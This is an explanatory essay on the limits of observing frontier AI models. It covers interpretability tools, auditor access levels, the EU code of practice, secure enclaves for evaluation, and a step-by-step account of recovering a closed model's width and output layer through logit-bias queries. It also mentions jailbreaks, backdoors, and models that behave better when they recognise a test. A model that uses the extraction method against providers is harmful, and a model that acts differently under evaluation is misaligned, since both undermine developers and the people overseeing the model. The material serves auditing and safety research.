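# Practical limits on observing frontier AI models

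## The claim that artificial networks are easier to observe than brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these values by adjusting them little by little until the program does its task well. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, are networks of this kind. A researcher who has a language model's files can print every value in it, feed it any text, save every intermediate result, and run the same text again with a single value changed. A researcher using a company's online service can send the model text and read its replies.

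No neuroscientist has ever had as much access to a brain as someone with a network's files has to the network. Functional MRI, a standard way to image the working human brain, typically measures blocks of tissue of 27 cubic millimetres, and each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) contrasts this with the "perfect access" that researchers have to each artificial neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, likewise describes "access and control that is simply not possible in biological systems".

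The contrast affects how people should study AI. Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Neuroscientists and psychologists built their methods for systems they could barely see into. If researchers can measure everything inside an artificial network, those methods may be of little use to either field. Their usefulness for studying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore depends largely on whether researchers have the models' files or only a text box.

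### How a language model computes

Modern language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width.

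A stack of blocks updates these vectors in turn. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for "bat" may start with components related to both animals and sport, and lose the animal ones in an attention step if "baseball" came earlier in the text. With *h* for the vectors that enter a block, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the update in two lines:

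*u* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*′ = *u* + MLP(*u*)

Both parts add to the vector, so the vector at any depth is a running total of what all earlier blocks contributed. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and they call its value at one position after one block a hidden state.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a table of learned numbers called the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes them as *y* = LN(*h*)*W*ᵀ, where LN is a normalisation step that rescales the hidden state. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24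 and 0.09. The logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which preserve the gaps between the logits but not their overall level. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Weights are the numbers a network learns, such as the entries of *W*, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers, such as hidden states, that the network computes anew for each input. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to the binary file of a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Olah co-founded Anthropic and did much to start the systematic study of network internals.

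### Who holds the weights, and what they can do with them

Some developers publish their models' weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, defines open-weight models as those whose weights, or parameters, anyone may freely download and adapt. The OECD lists DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as examples. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). Some APIs return a little more than text, such as log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. The most capable models are closed. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

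Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights rely on a few basic tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. In one case that Keller and Eisenmann describe, researchers ran true and false statements through the open-weight model Llama-3-8B and trained a probe on the activations of its twelfth layer. The probe then classified new statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

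Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that addresses this problem. It converts a hidden state into a much longer vector, with only a few entries active at a time, and reconstructs the original state from that vector. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

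Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes this as *h*′ = *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the direction and λ the strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that removing a single direction is itself a kind of steering, with a strength that depends on the activation.

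### Olah's six advantages

Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), written a year before the note on program binaries, compares the two kinds of research directly. Olah admits at the start that he knows little about neuroscience, then lists six reasons why artificial networks are easier to study. His examples of individual neurons come from InceptionV1, a small image classifier with public weights. Other examples involve an image generator and a game-playing agent, but none involves a language model.

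Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons in a brain, have limited choice over which ones, and can present a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they want, and Olah describes recordings over millions of natural images as nothing unusual. The measurements have no noise and the neurons do not tire. If researchers miss something, they can record from the same unchanged neurons later.

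Neuroscientists have put great effort into the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Olah points out that even a complete map would omit how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's files contain both the connections and their strengths. The rule by which each artificial neuron combines its inputs is also known, so a researcher can in principle work out an algorithm from the weights alone. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about doing this with a small model trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The weights implemented a method based on Fourier transforms that nobody had designed.

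Most current tools work on activations rather than weights, and *Weight Oracles* (2026) observes that they therefore need a specific input to provide any information. The same paper describes work from 2020 that used statistics of trained networks' weights to predict their performance without running them, accounting for at least 98% of the variance.

Image networks usually use weight-tying, in which many neurons share one set of weights, so a detector for, say, a curve exists in identical copies at every position in the picture. Researchers only need to understand one copy. Olah estimates that weight-tying cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. On a generous definition of early vision, InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons there, few enough for a small team to study every one, while the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons.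 Transformers also share weights, with each block applying the same ones at every token position.

A neuron that responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads may detect the whole head, only an eye, the way fur parts, or a watermark that happens to occur in dog pictures. More photographs may not settle the matter, because these things tend to occur together. Olah's remedy is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron respond more. If a complete dog's head emerges, with eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron detects heads, while an eye alone means it probably detects eyes. Olah cautions that regularisation, the constraints that keep such images legible, can also influence what appears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by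 training an artificial network to predict a real neuron's responses and optimising images against that network. Olah doubts that this gives the same causal evidence, because an image may contain things that excite the artificial network but make no difference to the real neuron.

Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch neurons on or off with light. Doing the same in an artificial network takes a line of code, and researchers can also edit single weights, which is a much more precise intervention. Olah cites researchers who removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, others who made a game-playing agent unable to see one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact, and a team that rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it back in.

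In the same 2025 conversation with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda gave an example from language models. A researcher asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, saves the activations, and asks the same about Babe Ruth. The researcher then reruns the Babe Ruth question, replacing the activations in one chunk of the network with those from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that chunk carried the relevant knowledge. This technique, called activation patching, requires a system that can be run twice under identical conditions except for one change. Brains do not allow this, because their neurons can respond differently even in identical experiments, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. In an artificial network, the experimenter controls the amount of randomness.

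Everyone who studies InceptionV1 has the same network, with identical weights, whereas two neuroscientists who study the same species still study different brains. Neuroscientists also lose access to the neurons they were recording when probes are removed, animals die or human volunteers go home, and the neurons themselves change over time. Olah and collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah could recognise by eye which neurons a colleague elsewhere had used in a picture on Twitter. Thousands of such identifications ("footholds" in the note) let one group build on another's work.

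Olah adds an ethical advantage, which is that researchers experimenting on networks don't have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of the experiment or seek approval from a review board. Olah also suggests that people should think about whether networks might one day deserve moral concern. Later writers have extended the list of advantages. *Representation biases* (2025) mentions complete control over training, which lets a researcher decide what a network learns from and then check whether a method of analysis recovers it.

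### The argument in five premises

Olah's note urges AI researchers to exploit their advantages to the full. Those advantages are not a case against neuroscience, and Olah did not present them as one. Five years later, Olah told Cosyne 2026, a large conference of computational neuroscientists, that language models are easier to study than brains. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah wanted to persuade the audience to come and help. Amodei also invites neuroscientists into interpretability, arguing that data are much easier to collect there. Although they cite Olah's note, He and colleagues recommend a whole toolkit from the brain sciences.

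The same facts can support a more dismissive conclusion, but only with further assumptions. Written out, the observability argument has five premises:

1. Every weight and every activation of an artificial network can be recorded exactly.
2. The researcher who wants these numbers can get them.
3. Using them is affordable at the size of model that matters.
4. Nobody can observe a brain to a similar degree.
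5. Observation of this kind yields an understanding that behavioural methods, and methods in the style of neuroscience, do not.

The conclusion is that methods designed for systems that are hard to observe, such as behavioural experiments, lesion studies and inference from sparse recordings, are of little use for alignment.

Premise 1 concerns what is possible in principle. Digital hardware must compute every activation to produce an output, so whoever runs the hardware can store the activations. Premises 2 and 3 extend the point to researchers' actual working conditions, and are easy to leave unstated. He et al. address access in a parenthesis, where they acknowledge that some artificial systems are behind an API. Premise 4 contrasts artificial networks with biological brains. Nanda has in mind probes in living tissue and the dissection of dead brains, though recording and mapping have both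 advanced since Olah's note.

Premise 5 has the most theory behind it. Olah points out that the number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them, so a study of inputs and outputs always leaves most of the network's behaviour unexamined. The weights, however, are a finite description of what the network will do on every input. Similarly, a programmer can read an operating system's source code instead of trying every sequence of keystrokes. Reading the weights is a finite task, though Olah expects it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

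Work by Nanda's team at DeepMind on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, also supports the claim. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when the models complied, a probe on their activations could still detect that the request was harmful. A tester who had only the answers would have seen no sign that the models represented the request as harmful. But Nanda said in the same interview that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and The Transmitter's 2026 essay *Trading places* argues that interpretability faces the same obstacles as neuroscience.

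### Which advantages depend on access

Premise 2 was never in doubt for InceptionV1, because anyone could download the network. With a closed model, most of Olah's list depends on that premise. An API customer can send as many stimuli as the budget allows but cannot record a single neuron's response to any of them. The customer also cannot inspect the weights or read an algorithm from them. Feature visualisation normally needs the weights to calculate, at each step, how a small change to the input would alter a chosen neuron's activation. Ablation, patching and steering all require changing the network's internals while it runs, but the customer can change only the prompt.

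Weight-tying is part of a model's design regardless of who has the files, but it saves work only for people who can inspect the neurons. Researchers without the files still have part of the advantage of a shared specimen. They can query the same hosted model from different cities and compare its answers, for as long as the provider keeps that version available, but they cannot point one another to a specific neuron, as Olah's collaborators could with 4c:447.

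## What outsiders can and cannot see

The developer of a closed model decides what access each outsider gets, so premise 2 of the observability argument, that a researcher who wants a network's internal numbers can get them, may not hold. Most outsiders are ordinary API customers. A much smaller group of auditors and evaluators tests models for dangerous abilities or checks companies' claims about them, and developers sometimes give them more access than customers get.

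### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the usual terms from software testing and added two of their own, "outside-the-box" and "de facto white-box" access. They define the main terms as follows:

- Black-box access lets someone design inputs for a system, run them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as some neurons' activations or the probabilities from which the system samples its answer.
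- White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Gradients are numbers showing how a small change to each weight or input would alter a result, and fine-tuning is further training on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests.

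An auditor with de facto white-box access can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

Other researchers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. Their black-box category includes the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), snapshots from different points in training, and "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with "black-box access" in this sense may therefore have much more access than a customer. The defence think tank RUSI, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on one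 set of terms.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous virus, and an investigator suspects it could give the right one. With black-box access, the investigator can rephrase the question, set up a role-play or switch to another language. A correct answer would suggest that the model has the knowledge, but even a thousand wrong answers would not rule that out. If the model answers correctly once in 10,000 tries on average, it has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tries.

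With log-probabilities, a form of grey-box access, an investigator could learn the same thing from a single query. If the right answer is one token long, its log-probability would be about −9.2, which the investigator could compare with those of wrong answers. This works only if the interface reports that token's log-probability.

An investigator with white-box access could fine-tune the model on a few questions of the same kind, then test it on material the examples did not cover. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. The investigator could also train a probe to check whether the activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. If both attempts failed, it would be more likely, but still not certain, that the model lacks the knowledge.

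With outside-the-box access, outsiders could also check whether the training data included texts about the virus, and they might learn from the company's own test results that an earlier version answered correctly. Neither finding would establish what the current version can do.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits miss too much. Testers cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, so when a request fails, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Testers also cannot rely on a model's explanations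 of its answers, because these tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answers.

Testers who have a model's weights can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images, because a token cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, but researchers have found workarounds. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising prompts on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones.

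Casper and colleagues' most important point is that querying a model can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box tester might compare the model's answers to self-described conservatives and liberals and find no difference in any of the examples. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If no classifier could do it, the model probably would not treat the groups differently in other conversations either.

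This is evidence of what white-box methods could do, and the paper acknowledges that they are hard to use in practice. It describes probes and similar tools as imperfect, and thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. It also notes that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, are among the best available. The paper therefore supports adding white-box tests more strongly than it supports relying on them.

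Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act. The company argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input and output audits. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for black-box audits. They ask what minimum access an auditor needs, and consider the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the finished model.

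Information about how a developer made a system can reveal problems. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with access to the training procedure might have questioned that choice earlier. But the same data, procedure or architecture can lead to models that behave differently, so only the finished model provides firm evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the finished model. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components. Black-box access exposes few secrets, costs relatively little, and lets auditors use the same test after a developer changes the architecture.

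Cen and Alur also argue that black-box results are more trustworthy for AI than for people. Hiring staff who know about an audit can misreport their preferences, whereas the results of querying an AI system "are guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. This is reasonable for the paper's main example, automated hiring tools that turn an application into a score. It is less reliable for current language models, which can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns. The guarantee also covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

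The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and suggest supplementing these audits with log-probabilities or tests on related open-weight models where necessary. But they doubt that auditors often need full access, partly because an audit tailored to each system's internals would be hard to repeat at scale.

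### What customers get

Companies have offered customers some grey-box features. Charnock and colleagues cite log-probabilities for output tokens and fine-tuning on a customer's own data, both of which OpenAI offered in 2023. They also cite GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each given customers some sampling controls, which determine how the software picks a token from the probabilities. A company that offered these features in the past need not offer them for its newest model.

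Developers share less of a model's reasoning. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write that frontier companies heavily restrict access to a model's chain of thought, its activations, and versions of it without safety filters. Both write for Tinfoil, which sells secure computing. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also gives hidden chains of thought as an example of something about closed models that third parties cannot see.

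Commercial services have drawbacks even for purely behavioural studies. Charnock and colleagues note that their safeguards can obscure what a model can do, and that query limits can prevent statistically reliable results. Replicating a study also requires the same model version to stay available after its successor is released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

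### What evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators had inconsistent access to models, limited information about them and very little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

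The paper separates three aspects of an evaluator's position: access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's internal tests and its safety measures. A company cannot fully make up for restricting one aspect by being generous with another. For example, a backdoor may remain very hard to find with queries alone, even for evaluators who have the entire training dataset. Evaluators with only a few days probably can't use a large amount of documentation.

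Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, which they match to standards in the EU's code of practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, training snapshots, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
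| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling algorithms, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus sampling settings, tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations, gradients and logits, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

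By this measure, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now with little security risk, although log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. On AL3, they wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes tests, but that these tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its own employees.

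### The EU's code of practice

The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its chairs say, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they drafted it assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought if it has one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories may provide access through an API, on their premises, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights. They may not train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules or, in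 most cases, delay publication by more than 30 business days. The requirement does not apply if the signatory can treat the model as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

Measure 3.5 does not mention activations or weights. An appendix gives activations, gradients and logits as examples of adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the appendices as promising such access to external evaluators, while Apollo Research reads the list as applying to in-house teams. Apollo wants official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access, and recommends that external evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the external evaluators don't need it.

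### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally unless the company makes a special arrangement. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without appearing in a public product, and recommend that audits cover internal use. Under the Code, companies have to describe how they manage risks from models they are developing or using, but the free access in Measure 3.5 covers only models on the market and their less restricted counterparts.

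Outsiders depend on what AI companies disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, ranked partly by how much auditors must rely on the company's own claims. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

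### Why developers restrict access

A frontier model's weights take a huge investment to produce, and anyone who stole them could use the model without its safeguards. Developers also worry about smaller leaks. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. An attacker with enough activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret, and evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass knowledge of it to a competitor.

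Charnock and colleagues add the risk of misuse. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or details of a filter's weaknesses could leak. Disturbing findings could also damage a company's reputation, but that reason is harder to defend because finding disturbing behaviour is the purpose of an evaluation. Someone also has to set up and supervise the access, often while the company is trying to meet a release date.

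Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. AI companies could likewise let auditors work with the weights in a secure room on site. Company employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But laws back up the rules for financial auditors, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether AI companies could hold outside auditors to the same standards as employees without similar laws.

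### Secure enclaves and glass boxes

Auditors might also work remotely, using an API that runs white-box procedures on the developer's servers. In one version, an auditor develops a test on a mock model and dataset, then submits the code to run on the real ones. The API would have to be flexible enough for serious research without letting the auditor reconstruct the weights from the results, which Casper and colleagues describe as an open problem.

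Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. If they send test questions through an ordinary API, the developer can read them, and the questions may end up in a later model's training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions. It relies on a chip with secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the owner of the computer can't read it. It also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software inside. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before uploading the weights and the questions. The enclave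 then runs that software and releases only the result. Both still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not work together against them.

OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as a case study in evaluating frontier models, in which Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied a biology dataset. But according to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2, a small, old model, and the test used five rows of data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes another prototype, which runs on Amazon's cloud. This one also publishes results to a register so that users can check that they are using the audited model.

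In 2026, Google DeepMind used an enclave for one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August, and Trask and colleagues published the details in November. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from a private benchmark on hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set.

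The pilot still required trust in Google. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected. The enclave was on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the software inside, even though the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The evaluators worked only with prompts and outputs, so they still had only a black-box view of the model.

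Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested deeper access. It used Tinfoil's enclaves to run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, with a tool that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this work 33.4% slower, compared with 6.7% for ordinary use of the model. Most of the difference arose because the tool makes the processor issue instructions one at a time, and each exchange between the processor and the graphics chip then has to be encrypted. Better software could reduce the slowdown. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to trust the enclave with a secret in this trial.

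Researchers have shown in separate trials that an enclave can hold a closed model and that it can give access to activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes combining the two in a "glass-box" evaluation. A standard interface would let evaluators measure what happens inside the model without seeing the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information they could take out. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface for evaluators has yet to be built and tested.

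Larger models would need many linked chips, but Trask and colleagues found that computing costs were no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and both depend on a developer's willingness to take part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

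## Recovering a model's width and output layer from its answers

In early 2024, two teams independently found how to calculate a closed model's width from an API that returns only tokens and a few log-probabilities. They could also recover the model's last layer of weights, the unembedding matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Providers have since blocked the easiest way to do this, and nobody has extended the method to a deeper layer.

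### Why logits reveal the width

A model's final step, from hidden state to logits, is a single multiplication:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is the final hidden state after normalisation and has *d* entries. The vector *z* holds the logits of all *v* tokens in the vocabulary, so the unembedding matrix *W* has *v* rows and *d* columns. The vocabulary size *v* is usually much larger than the width *d*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LLaMA, a family of open-weight models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

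The product of *W* and *h* is the sum of *W*'s columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of *h*. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* columns, so all the lists lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of a *v*-dimensional space. Similarly, all the points on a flat tabletop lie in a two-dimensional part of a three-dimensional room.

An outsider can find *d* without knowing *W* or *h*. They send the model *n* different prompts and put the resulting lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. This matrix equals *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The rank of *Q* is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others, and it cannot exceed *d*. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank equals *d* if *n* is large enough, the hidden states vary in all *d* dimensions and no column of *W* is a mixture of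 the others.

The standard way to measure rank is singular value decomposition, which writes *Q* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. With exact arithmetic, *d* of them would be above zero and the rest would be zero. Computers round numbers, so the rest are tiny instead, and the outsider looks for the largest drop, measured as the ratio between one singular value and the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the largest drop came after the 2,047th value. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, there was no such drop.

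The team tested the method on six open-weight models and estimated the width to within one dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, but the true width is 768. Higher numerical precision showed that the model uses all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen contribute very little. The method therefore counts only the dimensions that a model noticeably uses.

### A worked example

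Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden states (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4). For the third prompt, the logit of D is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the other logits follow in the same way:

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit for prompt 1 | Logit for prompt 2 | Logit for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
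| C | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 10 | −5 | 2 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of logits. The third column is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and the singular values are about 13.9, 10.5 and 0, so the width is two. C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so the outsider needs only the logits of A and B to calculate the other two.

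The outsider still doesn't know *W*. If its rows were (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −3), and the third hidden state were (7, 4), the logits for the third prompt would again be 3, 4, 7 and 2. In general, for any invertible matrix *S*,

(*WS*⁻¹)(*Sh*) = *Wh*

so a change to the hidden states can cancel a change to *W*. The decomposition provides *U*Σ, which equals *WG* for some unknown invertible matrix *G* with *d* rows and *d* columns. This is what researchers mean when they say they have recovered the layer "up to" an invertible matrix.

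### Piecing the logits together

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by up to 100, for example to stop a model from using certain words. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct all the logits.

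Suppose R is the most likely token and the researchers want the logit of a much less likely token, T. They add a large bias *b* to T, which lifts it into the top five, and the API then reports log-probabilities for both. Log-probabilities preserve the gaps between logits, so the researchers only have to correct for the bias:

logit(R) − logit(T) = logprob(R) − logprob(T) + *b*

If adding a bias of 20 to token T's logit puts its log-probability 7 above token R's, then T's original logit was 13 below R's. Each query can cover R and four other tokens, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

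The overall level of the logits stays unknown, but *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that it isn't needed. When the average is subtracted from each list of log-probabilities, the resulting lists still lie in a subspace with at most *d* dimensions.

Researchers who only want the width can save money by collecting logits for slightly more than *d* tokens rather than the whole vocabulary. Those who want complete lists can use the shortcut from the worked example. Once they have *d* complete lists, they can calculate the rest of any new list from *d* of its entries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries per list from at least 20,000 to about 800.

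OpenAI's API sometimes returned different log-probabilities for identical queries, possibly because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues sorted the answers by the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which a bias on other tokens doesn't affect.

The investigator with the virus question could have used the same methods to find the log-probability of a one-token answer far outside the top five.

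### What the two teams found

Carlini's team included researchers from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five models that it offered on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
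| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

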